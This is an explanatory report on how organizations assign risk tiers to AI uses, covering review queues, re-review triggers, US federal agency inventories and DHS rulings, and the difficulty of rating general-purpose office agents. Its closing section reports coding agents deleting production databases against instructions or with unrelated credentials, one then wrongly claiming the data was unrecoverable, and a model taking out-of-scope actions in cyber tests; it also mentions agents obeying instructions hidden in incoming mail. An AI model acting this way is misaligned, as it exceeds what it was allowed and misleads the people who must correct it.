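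Once a queue forms, people have a reason to avoid it. If the ranker is rated high risk, the manager waits three months. If it is rated medium, she might start next week, and the rating may depend on how she describes her recruiters' role. The analyst who sets the tier knows that the committee is overloaded and may start sending it only the worst cases without telling anyone. The manager may also give up on the form and have her recruiters use a chatbot instead. All of this shortens the queue, so a report to executives would show the process improving.

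Mills and colleagues write that some teams abandon good ideas and others "route around the governance bottleneck", and Thomson Reuters attributes some unapproved use in government to long approval cycles. Neither provides measurements. A company can check for this problem by tracking the share of requests rated high risk and the number of uses it discovers outside intake. If the share of high-risk ratings falls and the number of discovered uses rises after waiting times grow, the longer waits are probably the cause.

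The company can add reviewers, review several similar uses together or let the central team decide familiar cases. It could also raise the threshold for a high rating. That is risky, but an open decision, signed and dated, is better than letting each analyst raise the threshold quietly.

### From specialist review to risk acceptance

In specialist review, people with different expertise test the claims on the form. For the ranker, a lawyer would check the duties toward applicants, a tester would run old applications through the software, and a recruiter from outside the manager's team would read some of the low-ranked ones. They should record their disagreements as well as their findings, because otherwise the committee sees only a compromise.

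An organization can ask for more evidence when more people will use a tool. Duke's health system has a tool that searches patient records with a language model, and clinicians can save reusable tasks in it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes three stages. A clinician who uses a personal task must review the output every time. Before roughly 6 to 20 people use the task, a local team evaluates at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety. Before everyone eligible can use it, the health system has to approve it, and automated checks continue afterward. Only two tasks had completed this approval. This design lets people try an idea quickly while few patients can be affected, although 30 runs would probably miss an error that occurs once in a hundred.

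Reviewers should be able to approve a use with conditions. In Maryland, a high-risk project may get conditional approval, such as permission to run a small trial first or to launch with continuous monitoring. A committee could let the manager use the ranker for one type of job for three months, provided that recruiters read 50 low-ranked applications a week. It should then name the person who checks how many they read each week and decide in advance what happens if they fall behind.

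The conditions should include a plan for failures. Only 44% of the organizations in Schellman's survey had incident response procedures specific to AI. General IT procedures may be enough for the others, but they are unlikely to cover how to find and reconsider applicants whom the ranker wrongly rejected.

The executive signs the risk acceptance last, after seeing which conditions the team has met. Who signs can depend on the risk tier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chip company NVIDIA's rules for its own products. An independent committee approves assessments at the highest of five risk levels, and the leader of the business unit approves those at the second highest. A company that copies these rules should have someone outside the unit confirm the level. It should also give each acceptance an expiry date, so that a use can't continue on the signature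 of an executive who left two years ago.

### Why a tier goes stale and what should reopen it

A tier describes a use on the day someone assessed it. The ranker's risk can change even if the manager does nothing, for example because the provider replaces the model or twice as many people apply. Re-review triggers are the changes that send an approved use back to the reviewers.

NVIDIA repeats an assessment if the technology matures, components change significantly, operating conditions change, or a hazard occurs often or with severe effects. If the rating rises, the stricter measures apply before the next version comes out. Maryland's guidance tells agencies to reclassify a limited-risk system as high-risk if its use expands or new risks emerge. These triggers are sensible, but people can easily disagree about whether a change is "significant" or use has "expanded".

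*ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a proposed protocol for psychotherapy that combines AI with virtual reality, sets a more exact rule. A therapist working under light supervision must take the case to a committee if any risk factor's score rises by one point or the total crosses 8. The committee also checks for changes in the types of data the system collects and how long it keeps them. The designers chose these thresholds by judgment, but it is clear when a score has risen by a point.

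For the ranker, the company could write down these triggers, with someone responsible for noticing each:

- the provider changes the model or adds a feature (purchasing, if the contract requires notice);
- recruiters start using the ranker for a new type of job or in another country (the manager);
- recruiters open fewer low-ranked applications than the approval requires (whoever checks the logs);
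- an applicant complains of unfair treatment (the legal department).

Logs make some of these reviews much easier. Duke's health system records every use of a saved task and the response, so it can reassess a task after a model change and identify users a defect may have affected. Without such records, a reviewer who finds a fault in the ranker can't tell which applicants it harmed.

Slow changes may never trigger a review, so high-risk uses also need scheduled reviews. Maryland requires an impact assessment of each high-risk system at least once a year. According to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803* (2025), agencies have until December 31, 2026 to assess high-risk systems bought since February 1, and until July 1, 2027 to assess older ones. For a minor change, an analyst can confirm the tier in a short note to save the committee's time.

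A repeat review may also find that a use has to stop. If a change makes a system's risk unacceptable, Maryland's policy requires the agency to halt it unless the agency's head grants an exception after a thorough review. If stopping suddenly would disrupt public services, the agency may continue, but it must present a plan for fixing the problem, notify the people affected and let them opt out. The manager's company would face the same difficulty if its recruiters could no longer work without the ranker, so it should decide at the first approval how they would work if the ranker were switched off.

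### How organizations find out that something went wrong

A trigger works only if someone notices the change. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied who notices when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms, and considered incidents from 2020 to 2026. A keyword search and a manual check for relevance left 1,123. Removing cases of malicious misuse and misinformation left 568, and removing scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases left 480.

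Internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the others. A company that notices a problem and quietly fixes it rarely gets into the news, so these figures don't show that organizations miss 95% of their AI failures. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that databases built from news reports capture only a fraction of AI harms and favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A ranker that slightly disadvantages some applicants for years would probably never appear in such a database.

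Mumtaz and colleagues also searched the incident reports with software for signs that organizations had met their duties under the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and EU data protection law. They found signs of at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty in 87.5% of the 24 internally detected incidents and 5.3% of the rest. They project from this that compliance could rise from below 10% to above 85% if organizations monitored their systems as those in the 24 cases did.

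The projection is weak mainly because the comparison is partly circular. The software judged compliance with the monitoring duty from keywords and from how the incident was detected, so any incident that internal monitoring detected already had one of the two signs of compliance. This made a large gap between the groups almost certain.

The small number of cases is another problem, since the 87.5% represents only 21 incidents. Organizations that monitor their systems may also be better run in other ways, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. They warn against reading the projection as a causal effect and offer it as a reason to introduce monitoring first. Even if the projection were right, it would predict more signs of compliance in news reports, not necessarily fewer people harmed. Because the Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, a "non-compliant" incident in this study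 is not a breach of the law.

The count of 24 is more useful than the projection. Outsiders found nearly all the failures that became public, so a company should make it easy for outsiders to report problems. For the ranker, every rejection letter could include an address where applicants can question the result, and someone outside the manager's department could read what they send.

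## How US federal agencies classified their own AI uses

US federal agencies, unlike companies, must publish the risk ratings they give their own AI. Their yearly inventories appear to be the largest public record of organizations sorting their own AI uses by risk. Because every agency uses the same written rule, readers can compare how officials applied it and the reasons they gave for exceptions.

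Agencies' AI inventories are limited because agencies describe their own systems, and the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security didn't verify whether the uses in its inventory were AI, and one of the two cybersecurity uses listed was not.

### The rule in memorandum M-25-21

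In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the rule for classifying AI uses in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21. The rule effectively creates two tiers, high-impact and everything else. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. That includes effects on a person's privacy, health, or access to housing, credit, a job or a government service.

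The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one. It also appeared in the 2024 rules, and Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argues that it covers any important factor in a decision, even if other factors weigh more. Reading it as "the principal basis" is much narrower, because it excludes an AI use as soon as somebody also looks at a second document.

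OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk of people who apply to enter the country, deciding who keeps a benefit, and screening job applicants. If the personnel manager worked for a federal agency, her applicant ranker would start out on this list. However, the list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An official can therefore argue that the AI is not a principal basis, either to keep a use off the list or to remove it.

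To decide that a listed use is not high-impact, "an appropriate agency official" must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. OMB doesn't specify which officials qualify, so it could be the person who runs the program and wants the tool. The official doesn't have to wait for the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer can reopen the decision at any time and declare the use high-impact, and must give OMB the decision if it asks. The agency must also publish a summary of each decision and its justification.

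Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer, who sets up the process for classifying AI uses. The officer is the main check on a classification but is also responsible for promoting the use of AI. The officer can be someone who already runs the agency's IT. At DHS and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the chief information officer was also the Chief AI Officer in the fall of 2025, according to *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*, from the government technology news outlet FedScoop.

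Larger agencies must also have an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Members come from offices such as IT, budget, legal, privacy and civil rights. The board coordinates and governs the agency's AI work, but OMB doesn't ask it to decide individual classifications. OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, preferably those who are accountable for the program's results. An independent reviewer must comment before they accept the risk, but only on uses that someone has already classified as high-impact, and nobody independent has to check the classification itself.

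OMB tells agencies that an AI use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so managers can't settle the question with the answer they favor, that a person makes the final decision. OMB adds that risk can arise when AI merely informs a decision, or when it silently declines to act. But under a footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Officials therefore have to judge how much the output influences the person deciding.

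An agency that labels an AI use high-impact must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer a way to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet these requirements for existing uses or safely stop them. OMB allows agencies to avoid these safeguards in three ways.

| Way around the safeguards | Who acts | Conditions |
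|---|---|---|
| Rule that a presumed use isn't high-impact | An "appropriate" official | Written notice to the Chief AI Officer and a published justification |
| Run the use as a pilot | The Chief AI Officer certifies it | Limited scale and duration, a chance to opt out where possible, safeguards where practicable |
| Waive one or more safeguards | The Chief AI Officer, who can't delegate this | A written assessment that the safeguard would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, a report to OMB within 30 days, yearly recertification and a published justification |

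Deciding that an AI use is not high risk takes the least effort and removes every safeguard at once, so an official facing a deadline has good reason to try that first.

### What the 2025 inventory contains

OMB's 2025 file contains 3,611 uses, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register that someone outside government rebuilt from the file. Agencies classed 445 of them (12%) as high-impact. They marked another 110 as presumed high-impact but then determined not to be, about one for every four classed as high-impact. Anyone who counts high-impact uses by searching the file for "high-impact" will wrongly include this second group.

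Sources differ on how many agencies reported. The register and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) both give 41, which Brookings divides into 13 large, 17 midsize and 11 small agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 56 without explaining the difference, and may have included agencies that reported only common office tools or no AI at all. The figure of 41 is safer because two separate counts agree on it.

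| Agency | All uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

The first three departments account for 86% of all high-impact uses. The difference between Veterans Affairs (VA) and Health and Human Services (HHS) is the hardest to explain, because both work in health.

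The different missions of the VA and HHS explain part of the difference in how they classified their AI uses. The VA runs hospitals and decides on veterans' benefits, so its AI is often closely connected to a patient's care or a benefits claim. HHS funds research, regulates medicines and pays for care that others mostly provide. An AI system that helps a scientist sort research papers doesn't directly affect anyone's treatment.

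But the gap remains among health uses alone. Brookings counts 166 uses at the VA that support health and medical services, and 89 at HHS. Even if both of HHS's high-impact uses are among those 89, the other 87 don't have the label. The VA has 215 high-impact uses, so at least 49 of them serve other purposes. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact also includes the allocation of care in public insurance, which is close to what HHS does when it runs Medicare. The two departments have probably read "principal basis" differently, though showing that HHS read it too narrowly would require checking its entries one by one.

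The VA may also have applied the label unevenly. GovExec lists a voice bot for call centers among the VA's high-impact uses. But Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, count among the uses without the label a system the VA is developing to listen to calls to the veterans' crisis line and assess the caller's risk of suicide. Assessing a patient's risk is on OMB's list. The VA may plan to classify the system before it goes live.

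NASA attributes its low number of high-impact uses to research. According to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the agency told FedScoop that most of its systems aren't in operation, and that it had examined three potentially high-impact uses and found that none met the criteria. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18 the year before, mainly because it started to include research and development. Without NASA, the government's high-impact share rises from 12% to 14%, so the share can change just because an agency changes which uses it counts.

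Brookings also tested whether the new definition led agencies to drop the label from risky uses. Under the 2024 rules, agencies had flagged uses that affected rights or safety. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the flagged uses, 175 (85%) became high-impact and 32 lost their label, while 8 other uses gained one. The 32 included tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The matching misses any use that an agency renamed, but it suggests that officials mostly kept their old ratings.

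### How Homeland Security ruled out 46 uses

In January 2026, DHS listed 51 of its active AI uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Those 46 were nearly half of the 97 uses that were either high-impact or presumed to be, and many belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). OMB's file has slightly higher totals for the department, probably because it includes retired uses.

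For most of the 46, DHS said that the AI only supports a decision. One of them is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that uses generative AI to help ICE's deportation officers extract information from warrants and criminal records. DHS wrote that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and so aren't a principal basis for any decision that significantly affects a person.

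DHS has a reasonable case for not labeling every tool that touches an enforcement file high-impact. OMB tells agencies to judge the AI's specific output, and putting an address into standard form decides nothing about the person who lives there. Under a broader rule, DHS would have to run tests and appeal processes for formatting software. The department did label 51 uses high-impact, including a face recognition app.

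However, the reasoning holds only if officers use ELITE as the entry describes. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) cites press reports of an app that ICE uses to map "potential deportation targets" in an area. If officers use such a map to choose where to go, the output does more than clean up addresses. Even a cleaned-up address can be wrong and lead officers to the wrong home. The entry is too short for an outsider to tell whether the reasoning holds.

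Froude, who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward but wrote in a personal capacity, makes a better case about the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, which scans camera images along the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. DHS ruled it out as high risk because it "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go, and any arrest follows from that. Agents still decide what to do when they arrive, as DHS could answer, but sending armed agents to meet someone already has a significant effect, and often only the alert prompts it.

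A simple way to test such cases is to imagine the decision without the AI output. If ELITE only formats addresses, an officer without it would read the address off the warrant and make the same visit. Without the tower's alert, agents would often have no reason to go. The tower therefore looks high-impact, while ELITE's classification depends on facts that DHS hasn't published.

By the same test, the manager's ranker is almost the entire basis for rejecting the applications that no recruiter opens.

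DHS used this argument before M-25-21. According to Just Security, DHS at first presumed that all its immigration-related AI affected people's rights, then withdrew that presumption in many cases after applying the "principal basis" test. In the 2024 inventory, it ruled out a CBP system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles at the border, because an agent reviews the output.

A ruling that relies on human review may be sound when it is made but can go out of date. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. A Chief AI Officer has to recertify a waiver every year, but OMB doesn't require a yearly check of a ruling that relies on human review, even though the reviewers may since have left.

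### What a high-impact label changed at DHS

In January, ICE classified a résumé-scoring tool as high-impact. It started using the tool, which scored job applicants with OpenAI's GPT-4, that month, before finishing the testing, impact assessment, independent review or monitoring plans.

ICE and CBP had started using the face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, earlier, in May 2025, to compare people's faces and fingerprints with agency records. Eight months later, ICE had not completed an impact assessment and had no fail-safe or appeal process. This was allowed because OMB's deadline had not yet passed, but the label had not delayed either tool.

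DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, about three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had generally filled in its missing safeguards. It had also changed the status of several uses:

- CBP downgraded "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" to presumed high-impact but ruled out. It gave no reason and removed the safeguard information it had published earlier.
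- The department downgraded the "Consular Consolidated Database", which immigration officers use with face recognition to detect visa fraud. It explained that the tool works as an advanced search function and isn't a principal basis for any decision.
- The Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, became high-impact. It was the only use to move up.
- ICE moved its license plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and removed its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress".

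Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called CBP's change perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set" because the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence of it. CBP has a partial defense, because the form no longer required the safeguard fields, which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* makes mandatory only for fully deployed high-impact uses. But M-25-21 requires a published justification for each ruling, and CBP gave none. If the assessment had convinced CBP that the tool was less risky than it first thought, publishing it would have been the easiest way to justify the change.

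OMB exempts a pilot only if it is limited in scale and duration. ICE treated the license plate reader as a pilot without giving a reason, even though it had already put the tool into operation. If a company allowed this, a department could postpone review indefinitely by calling a finished product a test.

Bowman praised the upgrade in Answer Engine's classification as a sign that reclassification can work. But DHS marked an appeal process as "not applicable" to the tool, and Bowman objected that a mistake by it could take away someone's freedom to travel. Bowman also welcomed ICE's new entry for a translation tool because it described the risks and the measures against them. The entry also showed that the tool had been in use since June 2025, although the previous inventory had still listed it as not yet deployed.

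ICE had retired the résumé tool by July, about six months after its launch. In August the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But OMB's list presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. A federal manager with a ranker like the one in our example could now cite official guidance for either classification, depending on whether the tool "supports" the evaluation or is a principal basis for it.

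Auditors and critics disagree about how well DHS has done overall. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO concluded in February that the January inventory contained the required information, though the entries reveal little about how well enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE haven't met even the administration's minimal standards. GAO checked the inventory before the April deadline for safeguards, which may explain part of the disagreement. An inventory can also include every required field without giving readers enough information to judge a rating.

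### How procedures differ between agencies

Under M-25-21, each Chief AI Officer designs the process for classifying uses, and the results vary. FedScoop read about 20 of the plans that agencies published in 2025.

The Department of Transportation's Safety, Rights, and Security Review Committee advises the chief data and AI officer on whether a use could significantly affect rights or safety, and reports its findings to the governance board. Staff must record every ruling, waiver and plan for reducing risk in a central system. This process fills the gap in OMB's rule because people outside the program review the classification.

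The Department of Energy set up an agency-wide High-Impact AI Working Group, which wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. A checklist helps officials reach the same answer, but they can still fill it in too optimistically. The Department of Labor has a form for documenting how a use meets the high-impact requirements, and it reviews completed forms on an ongoing basis.

We can't tell from the inventory which procedure works best. Energy reported 29 high-impact uses, while Transportation reported one at most. Transportation's committee may have examined many uses and correctly found them harmless, or it may have been lenient. To find out, someone would have to reclassify a sample of the uses it cleared.

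Some agencies are further behind. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general recommended that the agency set up an AI governance board and classify high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB's deadline for setting up such boards had passed more than a year earlier.

### Blank safeguards and missing waivers

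The 2025 file has no information about safeguards for most of the 445 high-impact uses. It lists 45 with completed testing, 37 with a completed impact assessment and 16 with an established way to appeal. For each safeguard, agencies left the field blank for about 71% of the uses. A blank may mean that the agency did the work and didn't report it.

The 71% also includes pilots and uses in development, for which agencies didn't have to answer, so it counts some uses as failures when they weren't. Brookings used a better measure, looking only at deployed high-impact uses, and found that a larger share, more than 85%, lacked some required information.

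Much of the gap may come from the VA and the Justice Department, which together have 329 of the 445 high-impact uses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the VA had published less about its safeguards than the year before. In January none of the FBI's deployed high-impact uses had completed the required steps, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*, and a policy analyst criticized the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, for reporting nothing on safeguards for a second year.

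FedScoop saw no waivers reported in the plans it read in 2025, even though so many uses lacked safeguards near the deadline. Four agencies stated that they had found no use that needed one. Agencies had until April 2026 to publish their waivers, so there may be some by now.

The 110 rulings are the likelier explanation. An agency that asks for a waiver admits that a use is high-impact and has to defend the missing safeguard every year, while an agency that decides the use is not high-impact writes one notice. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the April deadline and that some removed the high-impact label. Some changes were probably corrections, since officials check a label more carefully once it has consequences. But a reviewer should be suspicious of a rating that drops just before its requirements take effect.

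DHS has since made it easier to waive its own rules. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). The prohibited uses include improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman objects that the privacy and civil rights offices don't review these waivers, that DHS doesn't have to notify Congress or the public of them, and that they never expire.

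The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions presumably still apply when the officer waives a safeguard that M-25-21 requires. Those conditions offer less protection when the officer waives a prohibition that the department itself set.

### One entry for thousands of users

OMB lets an agency report each of 20 common AI uses once, however many offices have it, because listing every instance would be impractical. These uses include drafting documents, summarizing long reports, sorting email, writing code and unlocking phones with face recognition. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* has a separate spreadsheet for them, with estimated numbers of licenses.

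A single entry is sensible for a tool that sorts email, but it can also cover a chatbot used by thousands of employees. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said at a FedScoop conference that more than three quarters of the larger agencies had reported deploying at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. If one of those employees asks the chatbot to summarize an asylum file and relies on the summary, the use may well be high-impact. The agency would then have to report that use individually, but someone has to notice it first. This is more difficult with agents, which can act on the file as well as summarize it.

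Joint reporting may also explain part of the gap between the AI uses agencies have and the ones they list. The FBI's senior AI official said the bureau has 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*. Newer uses, or uses the FBI withheld, could also account for some of the difference.

### What a company can take from this

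The "principal basis" test is a poor model for companies. Friedler proposes asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. That test would cover ELITE, the tower and the ranker, but also a good deal of harmless search software. It would suit a company with three risk tiers. The company could put every use that plays a part in a decision about a person in at least the medium tier, then decide which are high by imagining the AI output removed. Federal officials have no medium tier, so a borderline use gets either the full set of safeguards or none.

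A company should make lowering an AI use's risk tier at least as hard as waiving a safeguard. Besides requiring a second signature, it could give the lower tier an expiry date and keep the earlier assessment on file so the next reviewer can see what changed.

Comparing departments takes little effort and is worth copying. If the sales department rates 2 of its 400 uses high risk and the personnel department rates half of its uses high risk, someone should read a sample from both. The federal shares don't show what is normal, because they depend on how much research and office software each agency listed, so a company has no reason to aim for 12%.

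Much of OMB's list of uses presumed to be high risk doesn't apply to companies either, because it concerns powers they don't have, such as detaining people or granting asylum. The entries on health care, safety-critical equipment and employment would still be useful, and a company could add its own, such as credit or insurance decisions.

The biggest difference is that the agencies' inventories are public. Journalists and advocacy groups found the unexplained downgrade at CBP by comparing two versions of the same inventory. Nobody outside the manager's company could do that with its register, so its internal auditors would have to compare last year's tiers with this year's and ask the owner of each downgraded use why it moved.

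## Why one tier does not fit a general-purpose agent

Whether an organization uses a grid, a score or the federal "principal basis" test, it rates a written purpose. This works if the reviewers know the purpose when they set the tier and the purpose stays the same until the next review. The applicant ranker meets both conditions because it ranks applicants when the committee approves it and still does so a year later.

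A general-purpose agent meets neither condition. The approval covers a product and a broad description, such as "helps staff with office work", and employees decide afterwards what that includes, one request at a time.

Older office software has the same problem in a milder form. A recruiter could always rank applicants in a spreadsheet, and companies don't put spreadsheets in a high risk tier. But she had to read the applications and decide what earned a point. An agent can make those judgments itself within minutes, and it may also be able to send the rejection letters. This matters less for narrower agents. One that can only file expense receipts does the same thing every day, so a single tier suits it well.

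### How an office agent changes after approval

In an invented example, a company with 500 employees buys an office agent that can read and send mail, look up customer records and open personnel files. The agent works through the account of whoever is using it, so it can open only what that person could already open, and the analyst at intake counts no new access to data. She reads on the form that an employee gives every instruction, and she enters the agent in the register as "productivity, low". The rating is defensible given what she knows that day.

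In the first week, employees ask the agent for meeting notes. In the third week, a recruiter with 600 applications asks it to pick the best 20, and it does. She has not installed anything or changed any settings, so no re-review trigger applies. Meanwhile, the committee has yet to review the manager's specialist ranker. It will spend hours on that review, although the office agent is already doing the same task without one.

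The company then connects the agent to more tools and data. One employee asks for it to read the shared drive, and another asks for it to update the payroll system. The IT department treats each request as a technical question and checks whether the connection is secure. Employees may not ask at all. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 36% of employees reported sharing HR-related information with AI tools, 29% confidential company documents and 16% login credentials. Okta also found workers connecting these tools to email, cloud storage and customer databases. The agent in this example has roughly the access that employees already give real AI tools, though Okta sells access-control software and so benefits from alarming figures.

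Permissions that are harmless alone can also become harmful together. An agent that can both read personnel files and send mail might attach a salary list to a customer's email, which it couldn't do with either permission alone. An agent that reads incoming mail can also mistake text in a stranger's message for an instruction from its user. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time won't see when their combination becomes high risk. The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of permissions, from 3 pairs with three permissions to 45 with ten.

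Finally, the provider replaces the model. The company's list of triggers covers this, so the agent goes back to the reviewers, but they have little to test because the office agent has no fixed task to repeat. For the ranker, a tester can run last year's applications through the new version and compare the results. Employees also try things with a better model that the old one did badly, so the mix of tasks can change without anyone at the company deciding to change it.

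### Fifty high-risk tasks a week

Here are five things employees might ask the same agent to do, with the tier each would probably get if someone proposed it as a separate use.

| Task | Access it needs | Tier on its own | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write up this morning's meeting and send the notes to those who attended | Mail | Low | Colleagues can correct a mistake in a minute |
| Find an hour when eight people are free and invite them | Mail | Low | The worst likely result is a missed meeting |
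| Answer customers who ask where their orders are | Mail, customer records | Medium | Customers act on the answers, and no employee reads them first |
| Pick the best 20 of 600 job applications | Personnel files | High | Nobody reads the other 580 |
| Compare the messages and sick days of 12 temporary staff and suggest whose contracts to renew | Mail, personnel files | High | People could lose their jobs, partly for having been ill |

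If each of the 500 employees gives the agent four tasks a day, it handles 10,000 tasks in a five-day week. If 0.5% of them belong in the high tier, 50 high-risk uses go ahead without review each week, or 2,600 a year. The company's committee can properly study 8 cases a month.

The 0.5% is an assumption, and a real company would have to measure its own share. At 0.1% the agent would still carry out 10 high-risk tasks a week, and at 2% it would carry out 200.

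Many of the 50 tasks would be alike, so reviewers would have less work than the count suggests. If recruiters ask for a ranking 30 times a week, the committee can review ranking once and set conditions for every request, but it first has to find out that recruiters are doing it. The harm is also greater than the count suggests, since a single ranking task can affect hundreds of applicants.

Reading a sample of the agent's tasks is a slow way to find out whether any are high risk. If 50 of 10,000 tasks are high risk, an analyst who reads 100 at random has about a 39% chance of seeing even one of them. To have a 95% chance she would have to read about 600, which at two minutes each takes 20 hours a week. Even then she would find perhaps three of the 50.

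### Why neither simple rating works

The cautious approach is to rate the agent by the worst thing anyone could do with it. Australian agencies may already rate a broad product this way, which is sensible if the product has only a few known applications.

Rating an agent by its riskiest possible use makes nearly every agent with access to mail and files high risk, because an employee can paste a job application into almost anything. Suppose a company gets 400 requests a year, 100 of them for agents, and 15% of the other 300 are high risk. If all the agents are rated high risk too, the committee gets 145 cases a year and can study 96, so 49 are still waiting at the end of the year, about six months of work. An executive who opens the register also finds 100 agents with the same label and can't tell which can pay suppliers.

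The reviewers would have trouble even if they had the time. To assess the agent as a recruitment tool, they would need test applications, a definition of fair treatment and a plan for appeals. They would need different material for contract renewals and for every other serious use they could imagine, and employees would still think of uses they had missed. Meanwhile, the 9,950 ordinary tasks would be subject to controls designed for the other 50.

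Rating an agent by its stated purpose is convenient, but it makes almost no agent high risk, because almost nobody states that the purpose of an office agent is to choose whom to hire. The owner can truthfully write "productivity" on the form, since that describes nearly all the agent's tasks. US federal agencies do something similar when they report a chatbot for thousands of employees as a single common use. In the EU, the stated purpose may not even protect the company legally, because under the AI Act a deployer that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties.

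Any single tier is wrong for some tasks, because the five tasks in the table differ from one another much more than one agent differs from the next. If a company rates every agent medium, for example, the meeting notes get more checking than they need and the contract renewals get less.

### What agents did beyond their approval

Public accounts of agent failures usually describe what the agent could access and what it did there, but seldom whether anyone had assigned it a risk tier. They often do show some other approval, such as an instruction or a choice of test environment, and who was responsible for it.

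Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, tested Replit's coding agent in July 2025. He was in effect both the use-case owner and the approver. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, and he recovered it himself.

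Fortune's account mentions no risk tier, and one person trying out a product is unlikely to have assigned one. The approval consisted of plain-language instructions that the agent was technically able to violate. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". The company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

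Something similar happened nine months later at PocketOS, which runs a platform for car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, gave a coding agent a job in a staging environment, a copy of a system used to try out changes. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, calls the job routine and recounts from Crane's own post that the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups, using a credential unrelated to the job. Thirty hours later Crane was still restoring service for his customers. Most reviewers would have put such a job in a low tier because nothing in a test copy matters much, but that reasoning holds only if the agent can't reach the live system.

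The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, left a clearer record of what it had approved. Its staff tasked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was deliberately on, as was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organizations.

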